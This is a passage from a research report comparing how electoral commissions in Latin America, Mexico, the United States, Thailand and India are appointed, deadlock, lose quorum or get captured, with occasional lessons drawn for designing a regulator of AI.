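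The results also varied by region. A combined index of the recommended features had a strong negative association with perceived fairness in Europe and no significant association elsewhere. Having more functions was associated with lower perceived fairness in Africa and Europe, but with higher perceived fairness in the Americas, where many electoral bodies are powerful tribunals that resemble courts. An index of financial autonomy had a positive association with perceived fairness in Africa and Europe and a negative one in the Americas.

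Some of these results are probably due to chance. Klassen tested dozens of features with only about 20 countries in most regions, and reported associations as significant at the 10 per cent level, which about one in ten features with no real effect would reach by luck. Data were also missing for many features, so he had to infer details such as who counted the votes from where the counting took place. The negative results are too frequent to dismiss entirely, but they do not show that voters dislike secure tenure.

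Klassen thinks the most likely explanation is the large number of authoritarian countries in the sample, such as Belarus, Russia and Zimbabwe, where the commission is independent only on paper. He also suggests that voters may have been remembering the bad elections that led countries to create commissions, the same reverse causation that distorts comparisons of election quality. This effect would be strongest in Europe, which has both long-established democracies that never needed a commission and post-communist countries that did.

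One of Klassen's few encouraging results is that people thought elections were fairer where the electoral body was older. He infers that commissions learn to resist interference, and that the public takes time to notice because people remember a scandal longer than an uneventful election. But commissions also last longer in stable countries, where confidence would be higher anyway.

A comparison within one region avoids some of these problems. *Election Management Bodies and Public Confidence in Elections*, a paper for the International Foundation for Electoral Systems, compared public opinion in 18 Latin American countries. People had more confidence in electoral bodies that were non-partisan, independent and professional, although the relationship was "not strong". Confidence in the electoral body strongly predicted confidence in the results, and people who doubted the results were less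 likely to vote. The two kinds of confidence are linked partly because the same people answered both questions, and a generally suspicious person would report low confidence in both.

The three studies of voters are therefore compatible. Voters react to whether a commission behaves independently, which they learn from their own experience at the polls and from the news. The commission's legal design affects their confidence only indirectly, so its effect is small among similar countries. The effect disappears, or appears to reverse, when researchers pool countries where trusted ministries run elections with countries where commissions have been captured.

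Klassen found that people thought elections fairer where the media were freer, which conflicts with Kerr and Lührmann's finding. The results may differ because the studies held different things constant. Countries with free media tend to have cleaner elections and more independent electoral bodies. Klassen's data covered only the formal design of those bodies, so his estimate of the effect of media freedom may include some of the benefit of actual independence. Kerr and Lührmann separated the effects of the media and actual independence. They also measured how much criticism the media published, which is likely to be greatest where there is most to criticise.

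### Legislators and candidates

Politicians know far more than voters about how an electoral commission works. They negotiate over its members, deal with its staff and appeal against its rulings, so its legal design ought to matter more to them. Rosas (2010), in *Trust in Elections and the Institutional Design of Electoral Authorities*, compared surveys of legislators and the public across Latin America. Legislators had more confidence in elections where the people running them were politically autonomous, but this effect was weaker among citizens.

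An electoral body can be autonomous even if parties help choose its members. *To include or not to include*, an article in *Party Politics*, ranked Latin American countries on a four-level scale of party involvement in choosing these members. Legislators' confidence could be higher where parties had a role, but some forms of participation helped more than others. This can be reconciled with Rosas's result if the parties jointly choose people whom none of them controls. Each party can then block its rivals' loyalists, and no member owes the post to any one party. Legislators may also value having a say in the choice, however the appointees later vote.

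Even commissions with the best appointment rules face a winner-loser gap in trust, which is large among elected politicians. In *Elected Losers*, Cruz and Dausgaard (2026) analysed 8,141 interviews with national legislators in Latin America, from legislatures elected over three decades. They compared the same parties in and out of government, because parties that are often in opposition may have distrusted the system from the start. Legislators' trust in the most recent election was about 15 percentage points lower when their party was in opposition.

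The interviews took place one or two years after each election, so the figure does not reflect election-night disappointment. The legislators had all won their own seats under the system they now trusted less. The drop was 16 points in a smaller group of 559 legislators whom Cruz and Dausgaard could probably identify in more than one survey. The drop in trust appeared in both the most and least democratic countries in the region. It also did not depend on whether the electoral system had given a party fewer seats than its share of the vote, which would have been a reasonable complaint.

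Gaspard's study covers 49 elections in 21 countries outside Latin America, mostly in Europe but also Australia, Canada and New Zealand. The electoral body's actual independence had no significant effect on candidates' satisfaction with democracy, but its capacity had a positive effect. This does not directly contradict Rosas, because satisfaction with democracy is a much broader attitude than confidence in elections, and a recession or a corruption scandal can lower it. Most of the countries are also established democracies where governments rarely interfere with the count, so independence varied little. The fullest regression also held electoral integrity constant, which would hide any benefit that independence brought by making elections cleaner.

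Gaspard's finding is useful for countries like these in one respect, because politicians who already take independence for granted may notice money and staff more. Capacity had a clear effect among right-wing candidates but no significant effect among left-wing ones. Gaspard had expected the left to care more because it usually favours measures that raise turnout.

Politicians' confidence matters to an AI regulator because legislators will decide its budget and powers, while voters will rarely see its work. If these legislators resemble those in Latin America, members of the party that has just lost office will trust the regulator less even when nothing about it has changed.

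### When leaders reject the result

Politicians also shape what their supporters believe. *Public Distrust in Disputed Elections* (Hernández-Huerta and Cantú 2021) combined a record of which elections losing candidates had disputed with survey answers from almost 100,000 people, covering 49 elections in 18 Latin American countries. Voters trusted an election less when a losing candidate refused to accept the result, and the effect was greatest among those who had voted for a loser. Candidates are more likely to dispute flawed elections, so some of this distrust may be a response to the flaws and not to the candidate. That explanation fits less well with the larger effect among losing voters, since visible flaws should worry everyone.

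Some leaders have recently attacked sound electoral systems. Donovan and Bowler summarise research on Brazil, where President Jair Bolsonaro claimed before the 2022 election that electronic voting was rigged. His supporters had less confidence in the election if they expected him to lose. In the United States, research found that Donald Trump's claims of fraud in majority-Black cities and among Latino immigrants reduced confidence among voters with strong racial and partisan hostility. Experts rated election administration around the world about as highly in 2024 as in 2012, so a general decline in quality is unlikely to explain losers' distrust.

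Electoral bodies have had limited success in answering such attacks. Several survey experiments have raised confidence by telling people how officials protect the vote, but they measured it right after participants read the message. Robert Stein and colleagues tried the same approach in a large field study of conservatives in Texas and found no effect on confidence in the count or on beliefs about fraud. A commission that publishes its procedures still has to compete with a leader whom the doubters already trust.

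### Party control and trust in the United States

State and local offices, not a national body, run elections in the United States under rules that the states and Congress write, so pollsters can ask Americans which level of government they trust with elections. KSL's *Trust in election oversight splits along party lines* reports a national poll of 762 registered voters in May 2026, when Republicans controlled the White House and Congress.

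| Most trusted to run elections | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|
| Federal government | 38% | 22% |
| State government | 35% | 37% |
| Local government | 26% | 40% |

Republicans have traditionally been the party of states' rights, and they opposed a larger federal role in elections when Democrats proposed one at the start of Joe Biden's presidency. Josh Daniels, who ran elections in Utah County from 2021 to 2023, told KSL that he had not heard the same objections from congressional Republicans when Trump tried to change election rules by executive order. He said some members of Congress had "said the exact opposite things". Utah's Republicans were an exception, as nearly half still trusted local government most.

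The share of registered Democrats who were confident that midterm votes would be counted accurately fell from 75 per cent in 2022 to 55 per cent in October 2026, according to AP's *Democrats' faith in election results is falling but exceeds Republicans'* (2026). Republicans' confidence rose slightly over the same period but remained lower than Democrats'. Losing the White House does not fully explain the fall in Democrats' confidence. Trump had since tried to extend federal authority over elections through orders and lawsuits, and most Democrats called his attempts to influence elections a major problem. About six in ten Americans still expected a fair and accurate election, according to ABC News' *About 6 in 10 Americans are confident the election will be conducted* (2026), although most were not confident that Trump would accept a Republican defeat.

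Republicans then lost the midterms, and Trump initially accepted the results. Parks (2026), in *Trump initially accepted the midterm results*, reports that fewer than half of Republicans considered the elections free and fair, even though their party still held the presidency. Trump's acceptance did not convince most of them, perhaps because they had heard him allege fraud for years. But confidence rose among Americans as a whole. States United's *Survey* after the midterms found more Americans confident in elections than at any time since the 2024 presidential campaign, an increase that a figure for Republicans alone would not have shown.

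Voters' answers depend on whether they are asked about their own vote or the whole election. Van Green (2026), in *Broad Satisfaction With 2026 Midterm Election Administration*, reports for the Pew Research Center that 81 per cent of people who voted for Republican candidates were confident that officials had counted their own vote accurately, as were nearly all who voted for Democrats. Many Republicans therefore trusted the officials who handled their ballot but doubted the election as a whole, most of which took place in other counties.

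Americans also trusted local officials before the election. In States United's *Americans Trust State and Local Officials the Most in Running Elections*, a survey of 1,537 adults in May 2026, 65 per cent trusted the local officials who administer elections and 67 per cent trusted those who certify the results. Trust in state governors and secretaries of state was about ten points lower, and 46 per cent had no trust at all in the Trump administration on elections. Trust in the courts to judge claims of fraud was fairly high in both parties, at 57 per cent of Democrats and 49 per cent of Republicans. An AI regulator would probably have to be national and remote from most people's lives, like the institutions that Americans trusted least. A right of appeal to the courts might give it some credibility with both parties.

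### Design, conduct and rhetoric

The legal design of an electoral body, the behavior of its officials, and what party leaders say about them can all change how people answer surveys about elections. Researchers can seldom separate these effects because the three tend to change together. Nigeria's 2007 election was so badly managed that in March 2010 thousands of people marched through the capital, many of them demanding the dismissal of the commission's chair, Maurice Iwu. The government began reforming the electoral system and replaced Iwu with Attahiru Jega, whom people across the country regarded as politically independent. Public support for the political system partly recovered, according to Kerr and Lührmann. The recovery might have come from the reforms, from Jega's conduct, or from opposition politicians having less to denounce.

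Studies that compare countries face the same difficulty on a larger scale. Researchers can read a commission's design in the law and ask experts about its conduct, but few have systematic data on what party leaders said. Kerr and Lührmann came closer than most to measuring this by taking into account whether the opposition had boycotted the election or accepted its result, and their main findings did not change. But whether the opposition accepts a result depends partly on the commission's design. When a president can appoint the whole commission, the opposition can cite that to challenge any result it dislikes, and may persuade voters even if the count was honest.

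Experiments solve only part of the problem, because researchers can randomly choose which message a voter reads but not which kind of commission a country has. Comparing places within one country holds national rhetoric roughly constant, because voters everywhere hear the same leaders. Donovan and Bowler describe two such studies of the United States, which reached conflicting results. Michael Ritter found more confidence, and a smaller winner-loser gap, in counties that ran elections better. DeRagon and Tolbert found no link between how well a state ran its elections and how much its residents trusted them. Counties may be the better unit to compare, because voters meet county officials in person. Both studies measured how well officials ran elections, but not who had appointed them.

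## How party-appointed commissioners vote: Mexico and the United States

When a commission publishes how each member voted, researchers can check more directly than with surveys whether members side with the party that chose them. Two well-documented cases are Mexico, where the parties picked commissioners who were not party members, and the United States, where most commissioners openly belong to a party.

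### Experts or rival parties

*Partisanship in non-partisan electoral agencies and democratic compliance* (Estévez, Magar and Rosas, 2008) describes two ways of choosing an impartial commission. The "ombudsman" model relies on experts without party ties, while the "party watchdog" model relies on rival parties' nominees to police each other.

Experts have no side to defend, so they can decide a dispute on the evidence. They can also take up matters that all the parties would rather avoid, such as party spending. But whoever selects the experts may control the commission. Thailand's commissioners were non-partisan experts with single seven-year terms, yet Desatova and Alexander describe how the country's unelected elite captured the commission after giving politicians and the public less say in choosing its members.

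The argument for party nominees is that they make parties more willing to accept defeat. Estévez and colleagues think the trust of party leaders matters more than the trust of voters, because voters tend to follow their leaders. A party with its own nominees on the commission can expect a hearing, so it is more willing to obey an occasional ruling that hurts it. It also can't as easily allege a secret plot. Party nominees help most in a polarised country, where few people seem neutral to both sides. The disadvantages are that new parties have no nominees, the established parties may agree to go easy on each other, and the members may deadlock.

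### How Mexico's parties chose the council

The Institutional Revolutionary Party (PRI) had controlled Mexico's Congress for almost seven decades when a 1996 reform made the Federal Electoral Institute independent. Until then the interior minister had chaired the institute's governing council. The reform removed the minister and left nine voting members, a president and eight councillors. The lower house of Congress elected them to seven-year terms by a two-thirds vote.

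The parties had also agreed informally that no party could name a majority of the council. Under the same informal rules, each party in the deal proposed councillors roughly in proportion to its seats in the lower house, and the others could veto its nominees. The veto kept out open partisans, but a party was still unlikely to propose someone who disagreed with it about electoral law.

| Party | Share of seats, 1996 | Councillors, 1996 | Share of seats, 2003 | Councillors, 2003 |
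|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRI | 60% | 3 | 45% | 4 |
| National Action Party (PAN), centre-right | 24% | 2 | 30% | 4 |
| Party of the Democratic Revolution (PRD), left | 13% | 3 | 19% | 0 |
| Labour Party | 2% | 1 | 1% | 0 |
| Green Party | none | 0 | 3% | 1 |

In 1996 the PRI and the PAN had enough seats between them to elect the council without the PRD. Instead, they let the PRD have more councillors than its size justified, and the PRD also co-sponsored the Labour Party's nominee. The PAN accepted only two councillors in return for the council getting more power over the institute's staff.

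Parties could still put pressure on councillors after appointing them. They could speak but not vote at council meetings, appeal against decisions to an electoral tribunal, and threaten impeachment. Estévez and colleagues found 41 impeachment threats in the newspaper *Reforma* from 1996 onwards, made against 13 of the 20 councillors. Congress never impeached anybody, but it changed electoral law in ways that cut short the terms of most of the councils chosen since 1990, and it did so again in later reforms. Some councillors also had future political careers to consider. Juan Molinar, a PAN nominee, left in 2000 to join the PAN government and later became a PAN deputy.

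### What the Mexican votes showed

Estévez and colleagues analysed 1,699 council votes between October 1996 and July 2006. The councillors voted unanimously in 57 per cent of them. At least two councillors opposed the majority in fewer than 16 per cent, but this share grew from about one in ten in the early years to one in five by the end. Much of the councillors' work was applying a law that the parties had already negotiated. They also had reason to seek broad agreement because the tribunal could overturn their decisions.

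The 728 non-unanimous votes were the useful ones for detecting party influence. Estévez and colleagues assumed that each councillor had a position on a line, and that the chance of a yes vote rose or fell along the line at a rate that differed from vote to vote. They then estimated the positions that best fitted the record, which placed councillors who usually voted together close to each other. To give the line a direction, they picked two votes in each period whose political meaning was clear, such as whether to fine the PAN because a clergyman had campaigned illegally for it. The calculation did not use information about which party had sponsored each councillor, so if sponsorship were irrelevant, nominees of different parties should have been mixed along the line.

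In Mexico, councillors' voting positions mostly grouped by the party that had nominated them. In the first council, the PRI's three nominees had positions of 1.95, 2.15 and 2.28, and the PAN's two had 0.90 and 1.09. Over the decade, 18 of the 20 councillors had positions consistent with their sponsors'. Estévez and colleagues tested three periods and found that, in each, chance alone would separate the parties' nominees this well only about one time in a hundred.

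However, only four of the eight party groups across the three periods formed a tight cluster. The PRD's three nominees in the first council ranged from one end of the line to the other, and voted together in only 8 per cent of contested votes for which all three were present, compared with 90 per cent for the PRI's three.

The votes also cannot show why nominees resembled their sponsors. A party may have chosen like-minded people who then voted as they thought right, or it may have influenced them once they were in office. The difference matters for the nominees' independence, but either way a party has some assurance that the council will consider its view. Magar, Rosas and Estévez (2022) later allowed for changes in councillors' positions over time and found evidence "generally, but not entirely" consistent with their original account.

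The council ran credible elections despite party influence. The PRI lost its majority in the lower house in 1997 and the presidency in 2000, and the PAN, by then in government, fell to second place in the lower house in 2003. The losers accepted all three results. This fits Hartlyn and colleagues' finding that most of the gain in election quality came from ending one party's control.

### The council without the PRD

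In 2003 the parties had to choose a new council. The PRD demanded the council's presidency, the other large parties refused, and the talks broke down at the last minute. The PRI, the PAN and the Greens, which together had 78 per cent of the seats, then elected nine people without the PRD. A two-thirds rule gives a veto only to a party or alliance with more than a third of the seats, and the PRD had 19 per cent. Its place in the 1996 agreement had depended on the goodwill of the larger parties.

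The PRD immediately accused the institute of lacking independence. Three years later its presidential candidate, Andrés Manuel López Obrador, lost to the PAN's candidate by less than one percentage point and refused to concede. Estévez and colleagues cite surveys that interviewed the same voters before and after the election. Afterwards, half of PRD voters said that Mexico was not a democracy, compared with just under a quarter of PRI voters. The PRI had also lost, but it had four nominees on the council.

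The voting record does not support the common complaint in 2006 that the new council was unusually partisan. The PAN's nominees voted together in 89 per cent of contested votes on the first council but only 28 per cent on the new one, and the PRI's figure fell from 90 to 35 per cent. The fall is partly because four people have more chances to disagree than two or three. Still, it was the less partisan council whose result a major party rejected. High public trust did not prevent this either. In May 2005 nearly two-thirds of Mexicans considered the institute trustworthy, a higher share than for any other political institution.

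Estévez and colleagues conclude that the council lacked representation of the PRD, not neutrality. The PRD complained as soon as the other parties excluded it, which supports their view, but a single dispute cannot settle the matter. López Obrador had a strong motive to contest such a narrow defeat, while the PRI, which came third, had little. The 2000 presidential race was not nearly as close, so the first council never faced this test. The PRD also helped cause its own exclusion by asking for so much, and a commission that depends on every party's agreement lets any party walk out and later call the result unfair.

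Desatova and Alexander take the Mexican study as a sign that party representation may work better than non-partisan experts in highly polarised countries. They describe the evidence from other countries as mixed.

### The Federal Election Commission's rules

Mexico's councillors could decide by majority, so no single party could stop the council from acting. In the United States, either main party can block action by the Federal Election Commission (FEC), which enforces campaign finance law.

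Congress created the FEC in 1974, after Watergate. Garrett (2025) explains in *Federal Election Commission*, a Congressional Research Service paper, that congressional leaders originally appointed four of the FEC's six voting members. In 1976 the Supreme Court ruled this unconstitutional. The president now nominates all six and the Senate confirms them, although party leaders in Congress still suggest names. No more than three members may belong to the same party. Members serve a single six-year term but can stay on until they are replaced, and the president has no duty to nominate a successor when a term ends.

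Most important decisions need four votes, even when some seats are vacant. The seats have usually been divided equally between Republicans and Democrats, so an investigation, a penalty or a new rule needs support from at least one member of each party. The four-vote requirement keeps a governing party from using the commission to punish its opponents, but it also lets three commissioners block enforcement.

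### How often the FEC splits

Estimates of how often the FEC deadlocks range from less than 5 per cent to 64 per cent, mainly because people count different things. According to the Brennan Center, a policy institute that wants to change the rule, the then commissioner Ann Ravel found that the share of enforcement cases with a deadlock on at least one alleged violation rose from 4.2 per cent in 2006 to 37.5 per cent in 2016. Over the same period, the amount the FEC collected in civil penalties fell from $5.6 million to $595,000. *Is FEC deadlock good or not?*, a Washington Examiner opinion article that defends the rule, puts ties at typically under 5 per cent of substantive votes, occasionally rising to between 20 and 30 per cent. If the commission votes on five allegations in a case and ties on one, the case counts as deadlocked in Ravel's figures, but only one vote in five is a tie.

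The most detailed recent count of split votes at the FEC comes from *Supplemental Responses*, which three Republican commissioners, Cooksey, Dickerson and Trainor, gave to Congress. Of 451 closed cases that the FEC discussed in private session between April 2019 and April 2023, 289, or 64 per cent, had at least one split vote. In 64 cases, or 14 per cent, the members split on every vote except the one to close the file. The three commissioners argue that both figures exaggerate the division, because members sometimes propose motions they expect to lose to record their views, and because the FEC settles easy cases by written ballot without discussing them. Including 168 cases settled by ballot lowers the shares to 46.7 and 10.3 per cent.

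The lower of these figures, 10.3 per cent, is the best measure of how often the FEC failed to decide anything of substance in a case. But easy cases are weak evidence of how a commission handles a serious dispute, and a split over one major allegation can matter more than agreement on several minor ones. The series also cover different periods, so they do not show whether deadlock has grown steadily. In the Republican commissioners' own count, the share of discussed cases with only split votes fell from 24 per cent in the last nine months of 2019 to 13 per cent in 2022, which suggests improvement over that period.

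Deadlock also affects people who ask in advance what the law allows. Public Citizen's *Roiled in Partisan Deadlock, Federal Election Commission Is Failing* (2020) counted split votes on requests for advisory opinions, the FEC's formal answers to such questions. Commissioners split in 115 of 535 votes (21.5 per cent) between 2003 and 2019. The annual rate peaked at 52 per cent in 2012 and was lowest in 2018, at 8 per cent.

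The Congressional Research Service's *Deadlocked Votes Among Members of the Federal Election Commission (FEC)* examined the first year of the commissioners who took office in 2008. They deadlocked in about 13 per cent of enforcement cases, always along party lines. This pattern alone does not show why they disagreed. Members may have been protecting their own side, or the parties may have chosen people with different views of the law, as in Mexico. For example, a Republican who thinks campaign finance rules restrict political speech may vote against penalising a Democrat too.

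### The loss of the quorum in 2025

Vacancies, like deadlocks, can stop a commission from acting. The FEC needs at least four members, its quorum, to use its main powers. Before 2025, it had lost its quorum three times, for about six months in 2008, for nine months in 2019 and 2020, and, later in 2020, for five months.

The FEC lost its quorum for the fourth time after three members left between January and April 2025. According to Garrett, the Republican Sean Cooksey resigned in January to work for Vice President JD Vance. President Trump then dismissed Ellen Weintraub, the Democrat who chaired the commission and had served since 2002, effective 31 January. She and a group of Democratic senators called the dismissal illegal. Whether it was depends on the Supreme Court's rulings about presidential power. The Republican Allen Dickerson departed when his term expired at the end of April, leaving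 three members. If Weintraub had stayed, the FEC would have kept its quorum until October, when the Republican Trey Trainor left to run for Congress. The two remaining members, Shana Broussard and Dara Lindenbaum, are both Democrats.

The FEC's staff continued to publish campaign accounts, answer questions and receive complaints. But the agency had stopped resolving enforcement cases and audits, making rules, issuing advisory opinions and conducting most lawsuits, according to *Statement of Chair Shana M. Broussard on the One-Year Anniversary* (Broussard, 2026). In April 2026 the FEC told a court that it had no authority to argue the merits of a case against it (FEC, 2026). The Justice Department could still prosecute crimes.

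Gordon and Svoboda (2026) report in *Federal Election Commission Poised to Regain Quorum* that Trump waited until 11 February 2026 to nominate two Republicans, Ashley Stow and Andrew Woodson. Congressional leaders had also recommended a Democrat, Jonathan Peterson, but Trump did not nominate him (NOTUS, 2025). The Senate was slow to act on the nominations. Pending enforcement cases rose from 190 in December 2025 to 195 by March, and some dated from 2022 and 2023, according to NOTUS's *The FEC's Investigation Backlog is Growing* (2026). The FEC has five years from an alleged violation to seek a penalty, so delay can end a case permanently.

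The November midterm elections changed the Senate's incentives. Former Republican FEC commissioners warned the Senate majority leader that Democrats, once in control, could block Trump's nominees "indefinitely" (Greenwood 2026, *Former Republican FEC Officials Push Senate to Confirm Trump's Nominees*). A Senate committee approved the nominees on a party-line vote on 1 December. On 7 December the FEC still had only two members, after 19 months without a quorum. Greenwood (2026) reports in *FEC on the Cusp of Regaining Quorum as Senate Prepares to Vote* that the full Senate expected to vote that evening on more than 100 nominees, including Stow and Woodson, who looked likely to be confirmed. By then the backlog exceeded 300 cases, and about a third were close to the time limit.

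Confirming both would give the FEC four members for decisions that need four votes. Any member could block such a decision by voting against it, being absent or withdrawing from the case. Broussard told NOTUS that commissioners would have to do additional work "to get to four votes". Another resignation or dismissal would again leave the commission with too few members to make these decisions.

Like the FEC, the US Election Assistance Commission, which sets guidelines for voting machines, has run out of members. It had no commissioners from December 2011 to January 2015, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Commission Without Commissioners* (2026). On 9 July 2026 it lost three of its four commissioners when the administration removed them or let them resign, the news service Legis1 reports.

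### How many vacancies or votes stop a commission

How easily a commission becomes unable to act depends on the number of seats, the number of votes required and any rule on which parties must support a decision. The table compares the FEC with two alternatives. One has five seats, at most three of them from one party, and needs three votes to act. The other has three members from each main party and one independent, and needs four votes, including at least one from each main party. In all three, empty seats do not reduce the number of votes required.

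| | Four of six | Three of five | Four of seven, with both parties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vacancies that stop all action | 3 | 3 | 4, or 3 if they are all one party's seats |
| Opposing votes that block a decision when all seats are filled | 3 | 3 | 4, or 3 if they are all one party's members |
| Can the larger or an equal party act alone? | No | Yes, with all 3 members | No |
| Can a united minority or equal party block? | Yes | No | Yes |
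| Share of time without a quorum if each seat is empty a fifth of the time | 10% | 6% | 4% |

The last row understates the risk because it assumes that vacancies occur independently. In practice they come in groups, because one president and one Senate fill every seat, and commissioners often leave when a new administration arrives. Still, the figures show why an even-numbered commission with a four-vote rule is fragile. It can lose only two of its six members and still act, while a seven-seat commission can usually lose three.

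In 2025 the FEC lost a Republican, a Democrat and then two more Republicans. The third departure stopped the FEC and would have stopped a five-seat commission too. The seven-seat commission would still have had one Republican, two Democrats and the independent, who could have acted if they all agreed. It would have stopped in October, when the last Republican left. The extra seat would have kept the commission working for about five more months, less than a third of the time that the FEC spent without a quorum. It would not have made the president nominate replacements.

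A seventh seat would not prevent deadlock between the parties either. Under both the FEC's rule and the seven-seat rule, three members of one party can block a decision the others support. But the independent's vote could replace a missing vote from one party. If one Democrat refused to support a penalty, two Democrats, the independent and one Republican could still approve it, whereas the six-seat commission would need a second Republican.

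Another way to avoid paralysis is to let a majority of the members in office decide. A commission with that rule would almost never lack a quorum, but from October 2025 the rule would have put two Democrats in charge of enforcing campaign law against both parties. The Republican president might then have filled the vacant seats faster or dismissed the two Democrats. Any rule that keeps a commission working with few members makes it easier for one party to control, but protecting both parties makes the commission easier to shut down.

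### Who gains when nothing happens

If three FEC members want to investigate a campaign and three do not, there is no investigation, just as if all six had voted against it. The commissioners who want less enforcement therefore need fewer votes than those who want more. An empty commission cannot open any investigation. By the end of April 2026 the FEC had imposed no fines in that financial year, compared with about $3.6 million in 2022, according to NOTUS's *Trump Put the FEC on Ice; Its Return Remains an Open Question* (2026).

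Some of those who benefited also had the power to fill the seats. The stalled complaints included one against Trump's 2024 campaign committee and one against Mike Johnson, the Republican House speaker. This does not prove that Trump delayed the nominations to protect himself. The backlog also included complaints against Democrats, such as Representative Sheila Cherfilus-McCormick, and presidents and senators of both parties have neglected the FEC. But a commission cannot count on the politicians it investigates to fill its seats promptly.

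Former commissioners disagree about how much the paralysis encourages people to break the law. Weintraub told NOTUS that it "makes following the law optional". Brad Smith, a former Republican chair, replied that no decent lawyer would advise a client to break the law because the quorum had lapsed. A restored commission can still pursue recent violations, and in some circumstances the law lets a complainant sue the alleged offender directly. Such lawsuits are a weaker deterrent, because complainants have to pay for them and cannot investigate as the FEC can. Nobody can measure the effect yet, because most violations from the 2026 campaign would come to light only later.

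Careful campaigns also suffer, because they cannot get a binding answer on whether a doubtful plan is legal. They must either drop the plan or take the risk, while less scrupulous rivals go ahead. Trainor, whose resignation left the FEC with two members, complained as a candidate that the lack of legal guidance made it "kind of the Wild West".

If an AI oversight body could not act, who benefited would depend on what the law allowed in the meantime. If a developer could release a model unless the regulator objected, a company with a doubtful model would benefit from an empty commission and have a reason to lobby against filling the seats. If the developer needed approval first, vacancies would hold up every release, so the whole industry would want a working quorum, though it might also press for members who approved everything.

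## Case studies of capture and of trusted government-run elections

Party leaders in Mexico and the United States influenced their commissions mostly through powers that the law or a bargain between parties gave them. In Thailand, people outside electoral politics took control of the election commission, which had almost as much legal protection as a court.

### Thailand's five commissions

Thailand's 1997 constitution created the Election Commission of Thailand, along with new courts and an anti-corruption body, to keep elected politicians in check. Desatova and Alexander argue that the real purpose was to protect an "old elite" in the monarchy, the military and the bureaucracy, which had resisted democratisation since 1932. Neither parliament nor the courts could easily overturn the commission's decisions or dismiss its members, and it managed its own money. The committee that selected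 the commissioners was therefore very important, and its membership changed several times.

| Commission | Who selected it | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| 1997–2001 | A committee with strong party and public representation, plus judges | The 2001 election had faults, but nobody questioned the commissioners' integrity |
| 2001–2006 | A highly politicised process after Thaksin Shinawatra's rise | The Constitutional Court annulled the 2006 election and the Supreme Court jailed three of the five commissioners |
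| 2006–2013 | The military government | Elections were fairly clean, but the commission brought cases that led courts to dissolve two pro-Thaksin parties |
| 2013–2018 | A committee on which judges had gained power from parties and the public | The commission obstructed the 2014 election, which the Constitutional Court annulled |
| From 2018 | A committee with eight public representatives, whom judges picked | The commission favoured the military government's party in the 2019 election |

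Thaksin, who became prime minister in 2001, had such a large following in Thailand's two most populous regions that the old elite could not beat him at the polls. The army overthrew him in September 2006. The military government's commissioners counted the votes honestly enough for his allies to win in 2007 and 2011. But their cases against his party and its successor cleared the way for the rival Democrat Party to lead a government from 2008 to 2011. The commission also brought a case against the Democrats, but it took much longer to investigate and supplied far less evidence, and the courts acquitted them.

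The constitution that the military drafted in 2007 gave judges, many of them hostile to Thaksin, more power over choosing the next commissioners. The new commissioners were openly reluctant to organise the early election that Thaksin's sister, Prime Minister Yingluck Shinawatra, called for 2014. The Constitutional Court annulled the election, and the army seized power again in May.

By 2017 these commissioners had angered too many voters to be useful. Another constitution drafted by the military increased the number of commissioners from five to seven and raised the qualifications. Several serving members therefore no longer qualified, and the junta could replace the whole commission early. The new selection committee included eight public representatives, which many people welcomed, but judges could pick people who favoured the old elite. None of the commissioners selected had relevant experience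 of running elections.

### The 2019 election

Desatova and Alexander spent four months studying Thailand's 2019 election, with a team that observed voting at 61 polling stations in 33 of the country's 77 provinces. Early voting went badly in places. In one north-eastern district, about 8,000 people converged on a small hall after officials changed the venue that morning, and some waited up to three hours. Voting on election day was fairly uneventful, but that night the commission stopped the count at 95 per cent, and it took six weeks to announce the full results.

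The commission's most important decision was how to share out the party-list seats. Before it published the full results, most people understood that a party needed about 70,000 votes for one of these seats. The commissioners then chose a formula that gave seats to 11 tiny parties, one of which had won only 33,754 votes. These parties backed the junta's leader, General Prayuth Chan-o-cha, who remained prime minister with the help of 250 senators the junta had appointed.

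The commission also treated the parties unequally. It investigated the main pro-Thaksin party for letting an outsider influence it, but did not investigate similar complaints against the junta's party. Thai Raksa Chart, another party allied with Thaksin, nominated the king's sister for prime minister. The commissioners accepted her until the king objected, then asked the Constitutional Court to dissolve the party, which it did 17 days before the election. After the election they petitioned against Future Forward, a new party with 6.3 million voters, because its leader had lent it money. The court dissolved it, although the commission ruled that loans taken out by 31 other parties were legal.

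More than 800,000 people signed a petition to impeach the commissioners. No serious official investigation followed, and the commissioners sued some of the protesters for defamation.

### Did formal independence make the capture last?

Desatova and Alexander argue that formal independence helped the old elite keep control of the commission. Thaksin's allies governed for part of 2008 and from 2011 to 2014, and could have replaced hostile officials if a ministry had been running elections. But they could not easily dismiss the commissioners, because impeachment needed the help of the courts and the anti-corruption body, which were also formally independent and not necessarily impartial.

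This argument fits the years when Thaksin's allies were in power, but it explains less about 2019, when the junta was the government and a ministry would have answered to it too. Desatova and Alexander accept that the commissioners might have behaved the same way under direct government control. They argue more narrowly that independence would have protected the commissioners from the voters and politicians they had wronged, even if the government had changed.

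Judges also did much of the damage. The Constitutional Court annulled two elections and dissolved the parties, and it might have done so even if a ministry had brought the cases. Legal protection did little to restrain the army either. The army replaced the constitution after each coup and changed the rules for selecting commissioners, and elected governments had to work within those rules.

Thailand's successive commissions give some evidence about which protections mattered. The first commission behaved independently, although it had much the same legal protections as its successors. The main change in design was who chose the members. Politics also changed, since the old elite had less reason to interfere before Thaksin threatened it. Later events fit the argument fairly well. Future Forward's successor, Move Forward, won the most seats in 2023, which suggests the commission still allowed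 a largely honest count. The commission then petitioned the Constitutional Court to dissolve the party, and the court did so in 2024.

Desatova and Alexander suggest that party representatives might have suited such a divided country better than experts, although the representatives might also have colluded with the old elite. For an AI regulator, the most obvious powerful group outside party politics is the AI industry. A legislature might let technical experts choose the regulator's members to keep politicians out. If most of those experts worked for AI companies or hoped to, the companies could gain the influence that the politicians had given up. Long terms would then make the companies' allies hard to remove.

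### India's selection panel

India's dispute is about a governing party's influence over appointments. The constitution left Parliament to decide by law how to choose the Election Commission's members. Parliament passed no such law for more than seventy years, so the president appointed them on the prime minister's advice. In March 2023 five Supreme Court judges ruled in *Anoop Baranwal* that this gave the executive too much control. They ordered that a panel of the prime minister, the leader of the opposition and the Chief Justice should recommend members until Parliament passed a law.

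Parliament did so that December, and replaced the Chief Justice on the panel with a cabinet minister whom the prime minister nominates. According to Justice Datta (2026) in *Dr. Jaya Thakur vs Union Of India*, the law minister and two senior officials draw up a list of five names, and the panel then chooses from this list or picks someone else. The government therefore controls the shortlist and has two of the three votes, so the opposition leader can object to a candidate but cannot block one.

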